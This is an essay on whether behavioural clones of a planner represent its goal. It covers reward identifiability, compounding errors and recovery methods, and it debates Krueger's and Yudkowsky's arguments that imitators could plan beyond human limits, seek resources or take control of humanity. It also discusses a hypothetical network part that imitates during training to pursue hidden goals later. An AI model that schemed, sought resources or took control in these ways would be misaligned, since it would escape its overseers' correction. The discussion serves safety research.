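A preference for simpler explanations can favour the true pair over this pair and the reversed one by only a small margin. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Adding a few lines to the shortest program for the true pair gives a program for the pair without an objective. Some of these lines apply the planning function to the reward, which yields the policy, and the rest output this policy as a function that ignores its input, with a reward of zero. If the true pair takes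 10,000 bits and the additions take 100, the pair without an objective takes at most 10,100. The reversed pair needs little more than two added minus signs. These additions are short unless the programming language makes them artificially long. Counting running time as well doesn't help, because the function that ignores its reward takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would accept as correct is considerably more complex than the others. For example, it would have to specify why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for the conjecture but do not prove it.

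This result shows that simplicity can't settle which part of a program counts as the objective, or whether the agent seeks or avoids that objective. It doesn't show that a bare table of situations and actions is as short as a planner, which is a separate question about description length. The short program for the pair without an objective may still do all the planning and only label it differently.

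Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer already knows the policy for every situation. All the pairs then predict the same actions everywhere, so the choice between them matters mainly to someone who wants to help the agent, since picking the reversed pair would lead them to bring about the opposite of what it wants. A student has recordings of only some situations. Suppose the recordings show the planner going right to reach A, and then A and B trade places. Maximising the original reward and minimising its negative both lead left, to A, so the student predicts the new action correctly with either model. A function that only returns the recorded actions would still return "right".

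### What good prediction can require of a student

Many objectives fit the same recordings, so a student can predict the recordings accurately without representing the planner's true objective. At most, it would need to represent one of the objectives that fit. In the doorway example, a student that computes with the reward for the mat predicts as well as one that computes with the reward for objects. A researcher who probed the first student's activations for a high value on reaching A could find none and wrongly conclude that the student did not plan.

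Members of the class can also disagree once the situation changes. Suppose a student stores its rewards by state and action: 9 for stepping right from the doorway, 6 for stepping left, 0 for stepping right from the mat and −10 for stepping left from it. In the recorded layout this is the reward for the mat in different notation. If A and B trade places, the planner goes left, because A is worth 10 immediately and B, on the right, is worth only 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The student still assigns 9 to stepping right and 6 to stepping left, so it goes right. It maximises its reward function, yet it acts like a student that memorised "go right". Armstrong and Mindermann describe the extreme case, a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, which any agent can maximise without looking ahead. Finding a reward function inside a student is therefore not enough to refute the mapping account.

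This ambiguity does not prevent good imitation in the recorded environment. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that an expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a driver's speed and distance from other cars. A policy that matches the expert's expected total of every feature earns the same reward, whatever the weights. They proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that predicting an agent's behaviour in a changed environment is more demanding and may require knowing its specific reward. They compare this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules shift when economic policy changes, so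 a model fitted to the old rules will mislead.

### Watching the planner in several environments

Watching the same planner under different conditions narrows the set of objectives that fit its behaviour. Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity that no experiment can remove, such as the choice of units, from ambiguity that comes from having seen too little. In their example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y on the way is also rewarding, but less so. Adding walls that block off x reveals whether the agent then goes to y. In another maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If it stays wherever it arrives and its discount factor is 0.8, the reward at y must be more than 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of the reward at x.

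An experimenter who could rearrange the world at will would need very few such trials. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the best and worst states by making the agent choose between pairs, testing many pairs at once. In each remaining state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying put and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. For 100 states and a precision of a thousandth, this takes about 24 experiments. They also tested an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 by 10 maze where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried more than a thousand ways of inferring the rewards from a single maze, and even the best had a largest error on any square that averaged more than 5.

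Cao and colleagues show that a planner's policy in one environment does not determine its reward, even when the amount of randomness in its choices is known. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find, but the policy gives only 30 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. This leaves 10 numbers free, one for each state. If a second planner has the same reward but a different discount factor or sufficiently different dynamics, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

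The doorway example shows this by changing only the discount factor. With the same reward for objects but a discount factor of 0.5, a less patient planner at the doorway values A at only 5, so it goes left to B. The reward stored by state and action is still 9 for going right and 6 for going left, so the less patient planner's choice rules it out.

A second environment doesn't always help. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification fails if shaping the true reward differently in the two environments produces the same false reward. And if the environments differ only slightly, Cao and colleagues' equations become sensitive to small errors in the estimated policies. For a student, varied recordings can partly substitute for these experiments, though the student can't choose them, and the theorems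 show only that the information is available to it.

### How much rationality one has to assume

Observing the planner in more environments cannot remove Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity. A function that minimises the negated reward matches the planner in every environment, and so does one that returns whatever the planner does. Amin and Singh, and Cao and colleagues, get their results by assuming that the agent is optimal, or random in a known way.

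The corridor with A at the left end shows how much that assumption contributes. If an observer assumes that the planner steps toward its goal with probability 0.9, seeing ten steps to the left raises the odds of A over B by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. But a planner that wants B and moves away from its goal with probability 0.9 would take each step with the same probability as the planner that wants A. So no number of steps changes the odds between these two, and an observer who initially thought the second a million times less likely will still think so.

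In practice, assuming that a planner is roughly rational is often good enough for inferring its objective. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine prior knowledge with an expert's actions to assign a probability to each possible reward function, and their method relies on the expert being noisily rational. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that current methods can do well on many well-specified problems. They also note that people constantly judge each other's preferences and often agree, and they infer that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, beyond a preference for simple explanations. The assumption of noisy rationality fails when errors are systematic. A method that treats all errors as random would infer that someone who forgets her umbrella every day prefers to leave it at home.

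When engineers build a planner to maximise a stated reward, the assumption that it is rational is close to true by construction. An observer who knows this can set aside the reversed pair and the pair with no objective. A behavioural clone gets only recordings of the planner's behaviour, so any similar assumption would have to come from its architecture, its training procedure, or something it learned earlier.

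## Whether the simplest model of a planner is another planner

One assumption that a student's training might supply is a preference for simple explanations. Simplicity can't settle which part of a program counts as the objective, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, but it could still steer a student towards a program that plans. Krueger's argument in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* depends on this, and it has three steps:

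1. A flexible model with a reasonable preference for simplicity, trained to imitate human decisions, should arrive at a good approximation of the process behind them, and that process involves planning.
2. The approximation probably won't be exact.
3. Imitation might therefore produce a system that plans for something its makers didn't want. Such a system would probably seek things like resources, which help with almost any objective, and so could be dangerous.

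In Krueger's example, the approximation misses the limit on how far ahead the human plans, or an upper limit on the human's utility.

He also gives three reasons for doubt: the human may act on information that the model never gets, engineers may rule out planning-like solutions, and the mistakes may be harmless if the approximation is good enough. He says he is quite uncertain how much the issue matters. The question of what a student represents depends mainly on the argument's first step, particularly on whether a planning process is the simplest explanation of a planner's decisions.

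### Counting bits

Suppose a planner on a 10-by-10 grid always takes a shortest path to a goal cell, and the recordings show its move from every cell in 1,000 layouts of walls. There are four possible moves, so a table of the recorded moves needs 2 bits per cell, or 200 bits per layout and 200,000 bits in all.

The alternative is to write down the goal cell, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and one routine that finds shortest paths. If the routine takes 300 characters of code at 8 bits each, the total is about 2,400 bits. This total doesn't grow with the number of layouts, because the walls are part of the input. The planner is a shorter description than the table from the thirteenth layout on, and it also works in layouts that were not recorded, for which the table has no entry.

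Krueger's intuition rests on this comparison, but a table and a planner aren't the only candidates. Consider a rule of thumb such as "step towards the goal, and if a wall is in the way, follow it round to the right". Suppose it takes 600 bits and matches the planner's move 97 per cent of the time. Reproducing the recordings exactly also requires a list of the exceptions, which takes about 0.24 bits per recorded move. For 100,000 moves the total is about 24,800 bits, so the search is still much shorter. With fewer than about 7,400 recorded moves, the rule and its exceptions would be shorter. The rule contains the goal cell, just as the search does, so a student that used it would represent the planner's goal without working out how to reach it.

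The same counting shows when a student would infer the wrong planning horizon. Suppose the planner looks at most eight steps ahead and wanders at random if the goal is further away, and that writing this limit into the routine takes 100 bits. If every recorded walk starts within eight steps of the goal, the limit changes no prediction, so the shortest description omits it. In a room where the goal is twenty steps away, the student would head straight for it while the planner wandered.

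If the recordings do include wandering, a routine without the limit predicts it badly. With a 3 per cent allowance for errors, it needs about 3 more bits to encode each wandering step than a routine with the limit. After 34 such steps, the limit has saved as many bits as are needed to describe it.

The shortest program that reproduces a planner's decisions needn't be a model of the planner. A commenter under Krueger's post imagined a search for the shortest program that outputs a terabyte of human decisions. The result might be a simulation of the universe with a pointer to the hard drive that holds the data. The simulation would include the humans and their plans along with everything else, but nothing in the program would mark out their objectives.

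### What a network finds simple

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps that lower the log loss. It doesn't search for the shortest program, and the log loss doesn't reward brevity. A network with a million 32-bit weights could store 160 copies of the 200,000-bit table. Some researchers conjecture that the usual training procedure approximates Bayesian learning, which would give networks a built-in preference for some explanations over others. Even so, an explanation that is simple for a network may not be short in a programming language.

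One difference is that a program can define a search step once and repeat it in a loop as often as necessary. A typical network makes a single forward pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer usually has its own weights. If each search step takes up a layer, the network must learn the step separately in every layer that uses it. Walls on a 10 by 10 grid can force a path of more than 50 steps. If 50 layers each needed their own copy of the routine, the search would take about 120,000 bits to describe.

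| Description of 100,000 recorded moves | Bits, if a loop is written once | Bits, if each of 50 layers needs its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Rule of thumb with its exceptions | 24,800 | 24,800 |
| Search from the goal | 2,400 | 120,000 |

On the second count, the rule of thumb gives a shorter total description than the search until there are about half a million recorded moves. That number depends on the lengths of the rule and the search routine, which are made up. But the search has much less of an advantage in a network that has to relearn each step of a loop than in a programming language.

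A network could get around part of this limit by doing more in each layer. For example, it could store the distance between every pair of cells and repeatedly join short paths into longer ones. Six rounds would cover paths of up to 64 steps, though the network would have to track 10,000 pairs. So a single pass makes long step-by-step searches impractical but doesn't rule out planning. Researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside chess networks.

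*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) draws a similar contrast. Solomonoff induction is an idealised learner that considers every computable explanation and gives more weight to shorter ones. Byrnes says that it would converge on the actual algorithm of a system it was given to imitate, while a transformer would converge on whichever forward pass is closest to that algorithm. He is writing about imitating systems that learn as they go, but the contrast applies to planners too.

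A commenter replied that a language model isn't confined to one pass, because it can write down intermediate results and read them back. That would work for the grid, where a student could list the cells it had reached so far and then extend the list. But a student trained only on the planner's moves has no examples of such notes to learn from.

### Telling human planning from optimal planning

Cohen and Hutter reply to Krueger in their paper on the safety of imitation learning, published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025 after a preprint. In their restatement of his argument, "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so optimal pursuit of X may be the simplest description of some of the recorded actions. A learner that adopted this description would pursue X optimally in similar situations, which might involve taking control of humanity. This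 goes further than Krueger's own example, in which the model only drops a limit, though he has said elsewhere that his worry is superhuman planning.

Cohen and Hutter's main answer is that a learner capable of taking over the world should also be able to tell human planning from optimal planning. Optimal planning here would mean securing all available resources just to be sure of success, which no human has ever done. Even a person who spends hours on the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from such a planner.

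They also consider that the recorded actions may happen to be optimal in a few situations. A predictor has to model the whole dataset, and a rule that people act like people everywhere except in situations A, B and C, where they act optimally, would be cumbersome. In the grid, one routine with an eight-step limit covers every room, while a model that drops the limit in three rooms needs extra bits to specify those rooms.

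This reply, which argues from the whole dataset, works well for a broad record of human behaviour but is weaker for narrow recordings. Cohen and Hutter doubt that anyone could assemble a dataset containing only optimal actions, because people can't recognise which actions are optimal. But engineers could assemble one by accident on a small task. If all the recorded walks are shorter than eight steps, the planner's limit never shows, so the data provide no evidence for the argument.

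Krueger had a similar exchange with a commenter, who asked him to imagine a Bayesian predictor that considers, for each possible goal, the hypothesis that the human plans for that goal with superhuman skill. Each of these hypotheses implies dramatic behaviour that the human never shows, so the predictor would drop them almost at once. A hypothesis of human-like planning for a slightly wrong goal might survive. The commenter accepted that a good imitation of a human would contain an optimiser, and thought something would have gone very wrong if it didn't. But the commenter expected this optimiser to be weak, lazy and cautious because humans are.

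Krueger called this a very good argument but wasn't sure how decisive it was. He pictured a neural network learning through a series of sudden insights, with some memorisation in between. It might discover planning first, and only later discover that the planning has limits and relies on particular heuristics. Between those two insights, the network would plan without human limits.

In the grid, a student that had seen only ten wandering steps might be in such a period. Cohen and Hutter consider a related worry, that a learner might settle on the wrong one of two slightly different explanations. They reply that training scores each explanation by how well it fits the data, so an advanced learner will make the small change that improves the fit. That's a good reason to expect the period to end if the data show the limits and training continues. It is less reassuring about a student used before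 then.

Another commenter proposed using a second model to distinguish the imitator's actions from the human's. If the imitator did something the human never would, such as seizing control of a laboratory, the second model should detect it. Krueger answered that he didn't expect anyone to have an ideal detector in time, and that he was concerned with the systems people would actually build.

### A planning part that isn't in charge

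In a January 2023 tweet that Cohen and Hutter quote, Yudkowsky argues that an imitator of people must contain a part that reasons from ends to means. This argument doesn't depend on simplicity. Cohen and Hutter read him as also arguing that this part will find that gaining control over humans serves its ends, and will gain that control.

Part of their reply is that a plan computed inside a predictor serves as a prediction and nobody need carry it out, as in the earlier example of manufacturing computers. They add that the argument confuses two kinds of reasoning. Humans reason about means and ends decently but a bit lazily, while the kind of reasoning that leads to world domination uses every available resource. A predictor of human data might need the human kind, but they see no reason to think it would need the other.

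They also say the planning part would be dangerous if its available actions were to write values into the computer's own memory, because producing a plan would then carry it out. But giving it those actions as inputs wouldn't help it imitate a human, and imitation is the only reason anyone has given for expecting the part to exist.

In this reply, Cohen and Hutter concede a good deal to the goal account. The planning part they describe takes a goal as an input. Changing that input changes the plan and hence the prediction, so it is a goal variable. The student in this case therefore represents the planner's goal and uses it. Cohen and Hutter deny only that the student itself pursues the goal. Their concession is conditional because they say only that a predictor "might need" to simulate human reasoning. Neither they nor Yudkowsky tested whether any trained imitator does.

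A student might also contain an objective that isn't the planner's. Cohen and Hutter discuss a 2008 argument by Yudkowsky that good prediction requires choosing what to attend to, and that some part of the predictor must make those choices with the goal of predicting accurately. Yudkowsky worried that this part would seek control of the world in order to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part would have a much simpler way to understand its choices, as affecting only the computation it belongs to, because nothing it has done has visibly affected anything outside. Finding a goal-directed part inside a student therefore wouldn't show that the student represents the planner's goal.

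Cohen and Hutter use a related argument against the possibility that part of a network has its own goals and imitates well during training in order to pursue them later. The network would also need a part that computes what a human would do. During training, the scheming part would do nothing useful except approve that computation, which a constant "yes" would do equally well, so training should put the scheming part's weights to better use. Cohen and Hutter admit that the argument isn't conclusive, and that it is harder to make for networks in which the two parts share weights.

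### Why a good predictor may differ from the planner

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that the best predictor of a planner is a copy of the planner: predicting someone can take more ability than being that person. If you make up a nonsense word, any word will do, but a predictor has to work out which one you'll choose. An actress who plays you well enough to reproduce your mistakes has to know which mistakes you would make, but she needn't be prone to them herself. People can also spend hours writing a text, while a language model has to predict each token with only as many serial steps as it has layers. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if language models came to think as humans do.

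Suppose the planner on the grid privately picks one of the 100 cells as its goal. A copy of the planner needs only that goal to return a move, but a predictor doesn't know the goal and has to weigh all the possible ones against each other, as the student in the corridor did with two. If the planner computes for an hour before each move, the predictor will also need shortcuts, which may not look like planning.

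Commenters objected that the post's conclusion goes further than its argument, because training a model on a prediction task doesn't determine what sort of system the training produces. One also thought that little can be inferred about what a limited system will achieve from what a perfect predictor would need. Both objections also apply to Krueger's inference from what would best explain the data to what a trained network contains.

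### Imitating a planner in new circumstances

If the student contained a faithful copy of the planner, it should act like the planner in unfamiliar situations too. Imitation appeals to Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, for this reason, since a simulation of a person's brain would handle new tasks as the person would. Wyeth doubts that training a very large network to imitate people produces such a simulation by default, and he accepts Yudkowsky's argument that prediction is harder than simulation.

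Wyeth also thinks the argument suggests a remedy. Predicting a deterministic agent is no harder than simulating it, because running a copy once gives the right prediction. He suggests making the human more predictable by giving the student recordings of the person's brain activity. These recordings would become gradually more out of date during training, so that the student couldn't simply read off a decision already made. One commenter was sceptical, because failure in unfamiliar situations is a notorious problem in machine learning and he had heard of little progress on it. Wyeth replied that generalisation is improving in practice and that theorists are coming to understand it better. Nobody in this exchange had tested the proposal.

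Even an ideal preference for simplicity doesn't guarantee faithful imitation. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) studied a common safeguard that penalises an agent for departing from a trusted policy. They found that it can fail when the trusted policy is a Bayesian predictor's imitation of someone. Their negative results concern Solomonoff induction, which no one can run. They call this the work's main limitation, but add that a failure in such a careful reasoner is a warning about real systems as they become more careful.

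Alternatively, a student can ask for help when its explanations disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2021) describes a learner that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose a student takes both "go to A" and "go left" seriously. In the recorded room, A is on the left, so the two explanations agree and the student walks left. If someone swaps the objects, "go to A" gives walking right a probability of 1 and "go left" gives it 0. A student that assigns each action the lower of its two probabilities gives 0 to both directions, so it always asks.

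Cohen and Hutter proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability has an upper limit when the imitator acts instead. This holds even if the imitator hasn't identified the goal, but the demonstrator must be available to answer the imitator's queries.

Imitating a planner that learns raises a different difficulty. In a 2025 exchange with Wyeth, Byrnes proposed a test using AlphaZero, a chess program that improves by playing against itself. He suggested training a transformer on AlphaZero's progress from beginner to grandmaster level, a rating of about 2500, then freezing its weights and seeing whether it could continue the improvement to 3500, far above any human. Byrnes was confident that it would fail. Wyeth agreed about current methods but thought a future imitator could succeed if it could play about as many games as AlphaZero did.

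The test measures how well the student keeps up with the planner and gives little evidence about whether the student represents the goal. Suppose a planner spends a month learning its way around a building to find A. A frozen student could represent A as the planner's goal throughout and still predict the planner's later moves badly, because the student hasn't learned the building.

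## What compounding errors show about a clone's goal

When something pushes a planner off its course, the planner usually comes back, because it is still planning towards its goal. Behavioural clones often fail to come back. A cloned driver that drifts slightly towards the verge may keep drifting until it leaves the road, even if its steering almost matched the planner's on the recordings. A proponent of the mapping account might conclude from this difference that the clone lacks the planner's goal.

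Many clones may not represent the planner's objective, but drift is weak evidence of this. A clone can return to its course without representing any goal. For example, a state-action mapping that turns the wheel towards the centre line, by an angle proportional to the distance from it, brings a car back whenever the line is visible. A clone can also represent the objective and still drift.

### How small mistakes add up

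Supervised learning usually assumes that the data a model is used on comes from the same distribution as its training data. A clone breaks this assumption because its own actions determine what it sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that small mistakes can therefore compound.

Suppose a student makes a mistake on a fraction ε of steps when it is tested along the planner's own path. A run lasts T steps, and each step off the path adds a penalty of at most 1. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the student makes 0.1 mistakes per run on average. If each mistake added a penalty of 1, the average added penalty would be Tε, or 0.1. But the recordings it learned from may include no examples off the path, so one mistake can add a penalty on every remaining step. In the worst case, the student makes all its mistakes on the first step, in a tenth of the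 runs, and each adds a penalty of 100. The average added penalty is then 0.1 × 100 = 10, or T²ε.

This figure is an upper limit, and on long tasks it is too loose to be very informative. At 20 decisions a second, a clone makes 1,200 decisions in a one-minute drive. With ε = 0.001, the limit is 1,440, which is more than the clone would lose by being off course the whole time.

The calculation uses the planner only as a source of actions. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explicitly allow the expert to follow any policy, optimal or not. The same limit applies to how much worse a clone does than its expert, whether the expert is a planner or a machine running through a pointless routine. If a clone of the machine drifts, the cause can't be a failure to learn the machine's goal, because the machine has none.

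### Longer tasks without larger losses

The factor of T² also depends on how the student trains. If the training loss counts mistakes, the standard guarantee limits the average number of mistakes per step, and that limit depends on the number of recordings but not their length. With a limit of one mistake per thousand steps, the student could make a mistake in one out of ten 100-step runs and in every 1,000-step run.

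Foster and colleagues analysed training with the log loss instead. The log losses of the steps in a recording add up to the log loss of the whole recording, so the student is in effect fitting whole runs. This limits the share of runs that contain any mistake, and the limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of recordings, whatever their length. The proof also uses the fact that the student and the planner pass through the same states until the student's first mistake. The chance that a run contains a mistake is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, so the limit still holds when the student takes over.

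If one run in a thousand contains a mistake and a run can lose at most 100, the average loss is at most 0.1. A single mistake may still ruin the rest of a run, but such runs are rare.

The result requires that the planner act deterministically, that the student be able to represent the planner's policy exactly, and that the student use the same parameters at every step instead of learning a separate rule for each. If the planner's actions are partly random, the loss shrinks only with the square root of the number of recordings. Foster and colleagues also trained clones on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the clones' shortfall against the expert did not grow with the length of the task. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that clones are often unstable in practice, and think existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

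Changing the loss can remove the error's dependence on task length without giving the student a goal. The student that learned "go left" never drifts in the room where A is always on the left, however many times it walks to A. So staying on course doesn't show that a clone represents the goal either.

### Students that know the objective and still drift

Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires that the student can match the planner's action exactly. This is realistic when there are four possible moves, but a steering angle can take any value, so the student will nearly always be slightly wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies what happens to these errors when the student acts.

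One of their illustrations uses a single quantity x, the offset from the course. At each step, x becomes ξρx + u, where u is the student's correction. The student knows ρ, which is greater than 1, but not whether the sign ξ is +1 or −1. If ρ is 1.5, an uncorrected offset grows by half at each step, staying on the same side if ξ is +1 and switching sides if ξ is −1. The planner knows the sign and cancels the offset exactly. But the planner's recordings never leave the course, so they contain no corrections to learn from.

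Suppose the student has exactly the planner's objective, to keep x at zero, and corrects by u = kx. Each step then multiplies the offset by either 1.5 + k or −1.5 + k, depending on the sign of the 1.5 term. For any k, at least one of these factors is 1.5 or more in size. If the sign gives that factor, an offset of 0.001 grows to 3.3 or more in 20 steps. The student drifts because it doesn't know how the world responds to its actions, and knowing the objective doesn't help. A student that remembered the previous step could work out the sign by comparing the two offsets, and then bring x back to zero.

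That example is unstable, meaning that disturbances grow if nobody acts. Simchowitz and colleagues' main theorem covers stable environments, where disturbances die out by themselves. They constructed two environments, each with its own planner, that the student cannot tell apart from the planners' recordings. Each planner's corrections keep its own environment steady but would destabilise the other. A student could keep either environment steady by doing nothing, but then it would fail to imitate the behaviour in the recordings. If the student's average action is a smooth function of its current state, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state, then in at least one of the environments its error grows by at least 5% per step, or about 130-fold over 100 steps, until it reaches a ceiling.

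The theorem doesn't depend on how the student learns. It covers inverse reinforcement learning from the recordings alone. It also covers students who are told the cost, because the cost is the same in both environments. A student that knew the dynamics could avoid the error. If the environment may be unstable, another of their theorems covers every method and every kind of policy, unless the student can interact further with the environment or the planner. In that case, the error can double at each step until it reaches a ceiling.

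They also trained students on a simulated version of the stable problem. As training continued, an ordinary clone's error on held-out recordings fell, while its error when controlling the system rose. Random actions did better than all the learned policies they compared, because the system settles by itself unless something pushes it systematically the wrong way. Random actions serve no objective, so staying close to the course in this environment is not evidence that a policy has one.

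### Staying on course by reacting less

Engineers often improve clones with action chunking, in which the student predicts several actions at once and carries them all out before observing the results. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially when the environment is stable by itself. During a chunk, a small deviation has time to die out. A student that observes every step responds to each deviation, which can make the next one larger.

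The improvement from action chunking is hard to reconcile with the idea that clones drift because they have no goal to return to. An agent trying to reach a goal normally benefits from observing its surroundings often. If a clone does better by observing less often, its reactions were probably pushing it off course. Chunking reduces the number of reactions without adding any information about the goal.

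If the environment isn't stable by itself, chunking is not enough and the recordings have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions during recording, which pushes the expert slightly off its path, so the recordings include its corrections. They found that noise of a fixed size is enough in theory, so the expert doesn't have to respond to the student's particular mistakes. On a simulated running robot, this worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert.

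The proof assumes that the expert recovers from bounded disturbances. This is a property of the expert's behaviour, and the lane-keeping rule has it. The explanation of why chunking or noise works does not involve the expert's objective.

### What recovery data teach

The best-known way to teach a clone to recover from mistakes is DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. The clone acts, an expert labels each state the clone reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the clone trains again on the old and new examples together. After several rounds, the training data include the states that the clone's own mistakes lead to and what to do in them. A single mistake then does less damage, but how much less depends on whether recovery is possible, which it isn't after a car has gone over a cliff, for example.

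DAgger's labels are still pairs of situation and action. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, note that earlier interactive methods of this kind neither need nor benefit from information about the cost of actions, and they extend the approach to use it. A DAgger student can therefore learn to recover from errors without being told the goal.

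The student might infer the planner's goal from the directions the planner gives as labels. Suppose the goal, A, is 10 metres north of a planner that walks straight to it. A researcher moves the student 2 metres east of the planner's starting point and asks the planner for the right direction. The planner points straight at A, about 11 degrees west of north, rather than back to its original path. If the student is 2 metres south and 2 metres east of A, the planner points 45 degrees west of north. Lines drawn from many such positions in the labelled directions all meet at A, and "head for that spot" describes them much more briefly than a list of positions and angles.

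So recovery data do push the student somewhat towards representing the goal. But if A never moves, the labels are the same whether the goal is A or the spot where it stands. And if every push is small, the student can fit the labels by adjusting its heading in proportion to its distance from the line, without working out where the directions meet.

Other recovery data teach a student only to return to the recorded path. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, Park and Lee (2026) used existing recordings, with no further access to the expert, to train students that control simulated robot arms and predict 20 moves at a time. During training, they slightly alter the student's reading of its joints, as if the arm had been knocked out of position. They then require only the last 10 predicted moves to match the recording, so the student can use the first 10 to return to the recorded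 path.

Across 51 tasks, this raised the average success rate of each of the six kinds of student Park and Lee tested. A transformer went from 57.4 to 67.7 per cent, and a diffusion model, which generates its moves by gradually removing noise, from 47.6 to 56.0 per cent. These figures use the best setting for each task, which favours the new method. When they instead required all 20 moves to match the recording despite the false reading, the gains were small and two of the six students did worse.

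They also measured whether the predicted moves brought the arm closer to the recorded positions. Without the new training, the distance generally grew over the 20 moves. With it, four kinds of student ended closer than they started, and the other two still moved away, but by less.

The training target is the rest of the recorded path. The method adds no examples of the expert correcting a mistake and no new information about what the task is for, yet the students recover more often. They may have learned something about each task's goal from the original recordings, but their improved recovery doesn't show whether they did. If a knock moved the arm off the recorded path and closer to the object it was supposed to grasp, the method would still train it to rejoin the path.

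### Copying the wrong cue

A clone can also fail because it has learned to act on the wrong signal. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called this causal confusion in 2019. In their example, a dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A clone whose input includes the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, because the two go together in nearly every frame. It then predicts braking very well on the recordings, but when it drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so the light can't trigger the braking. Such a clone drives worse than one that can't see the dashboard.

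A closely related failure, sometimes called the copycat problem, occurs when a student learns to copy its own past actions. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and then pulls away. At 20 decisions per second, the recording contains 600 decisions, 599 of which repeat the one before. A student that can see its previous action and always repeats it has an error rate of about 0.17 per cent, but if it stops at a light it will never leave.

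Both failures are better evidence for the mapping account than compounding errors are. A student that braked to avoid hitting something would look at the road. But the failures show only that this student, trained on these recordings, relied on an easier signal. If the light were hidden, or the recordings contained more starts and stops, the same network might learn to use the road. The failures also don't show which signals the student would use in other decisions.

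Even a student that infers the planner's goal can end up copying its own actions. Suppose the planner in the two-goal corridor takes one step left, and the student that tracks its goal then takes over, sampling each step from its own predictions. The student starts with a probability of 0.9 that the goal is A, and then updates on its own steps as if the planner had taken them. If it happens to go right twice, B becomes the more probable goal, and the student becomes more likely to go right again. In a long corridor, it ends up assigning almost all the probability to one goal, and in one run out of ten that goal is B, even when the planner's goal was A.

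This student has a goal variable and uses it at every step. It errs by applying Bayes' rule to actions the planner didn't take. To an observer, it looks like a clone that makes a few random errors and drifts in the wrong direction.

### A driving clone that found its way back

Some clones do recover from their errors. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained a small network to drive in a simulator by copying about 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot. Kieto reports that the clone, making 20 decisions a second (72,000 an hour), drove for hours without a collision, alone on the road, on routes from its training set and on others. The car sometimes left its lane or the road, but the clone steered it back and kept driving.

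The training data contained no demonstrations of recovery and no DAgger recordings. Kieto had built a tool for recording recoveries, but confirmed that its recordings dated from a week after the network was trained. The only off-course driving in the data came at the start of the recordings, when the car was up to 0.25 metres to one side and up to 3 degrees off its heading, so the autopilot had to make a small correction. The clone recovered from much larger deviations.

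Kieto hypothesises that the small corrections at the start of each recording generalised to larger ones, and says this still has to be tested. The student might look as though it has learned what the autopilot is trying to do, but he doesn't claim that or any other mechanism. He observed the recoveries himself by watching the car, and has no recovery rate, fixed set of routes or repeated training runs.

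The clone may recover simply by steering towards points it is given. At every step, the simulator uses its map and the car's true position to calculate 25 points along the centre of the lane ahead, 2 metres apart, and passes them to the clone. If the car is 3 metres to the right of the lane, the points appear to its left. A network that has learned to steer towards the points will return from 3 metres as it does from 0.25, much as the student that turned towards red could reach A from most places. During recording, the simulator also drew guide points on the road, which were visible in the camera images. Removing the points would show how much the recoveries depend on them, but Kieto hasn't run that experiment.

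It is also unclear what goal the clone could have learned. The autopilot chose its turns at random and had no destination. At a junction, the points follow the first branch on the map, which may not be the one the autopilot took. Keeping to a lane is an objective of a sort, but mapping lane position to steering angle achieves it so well that a clone with only that mapping would drive almost the same as one that represented the objective.

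The network doesn't receive its own past controls, so it can't directly copy them, an error that can leave a car stuck at a traffic light. But it could partly infer them from the speed and acceleration it receives for the last quarter of a second. Kieto's data contained few of the stops that would expose this problem, because the autopilot ignored traffic lights while he was recording and there was no other traffic.

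### Controlled pushes and the direction of drift

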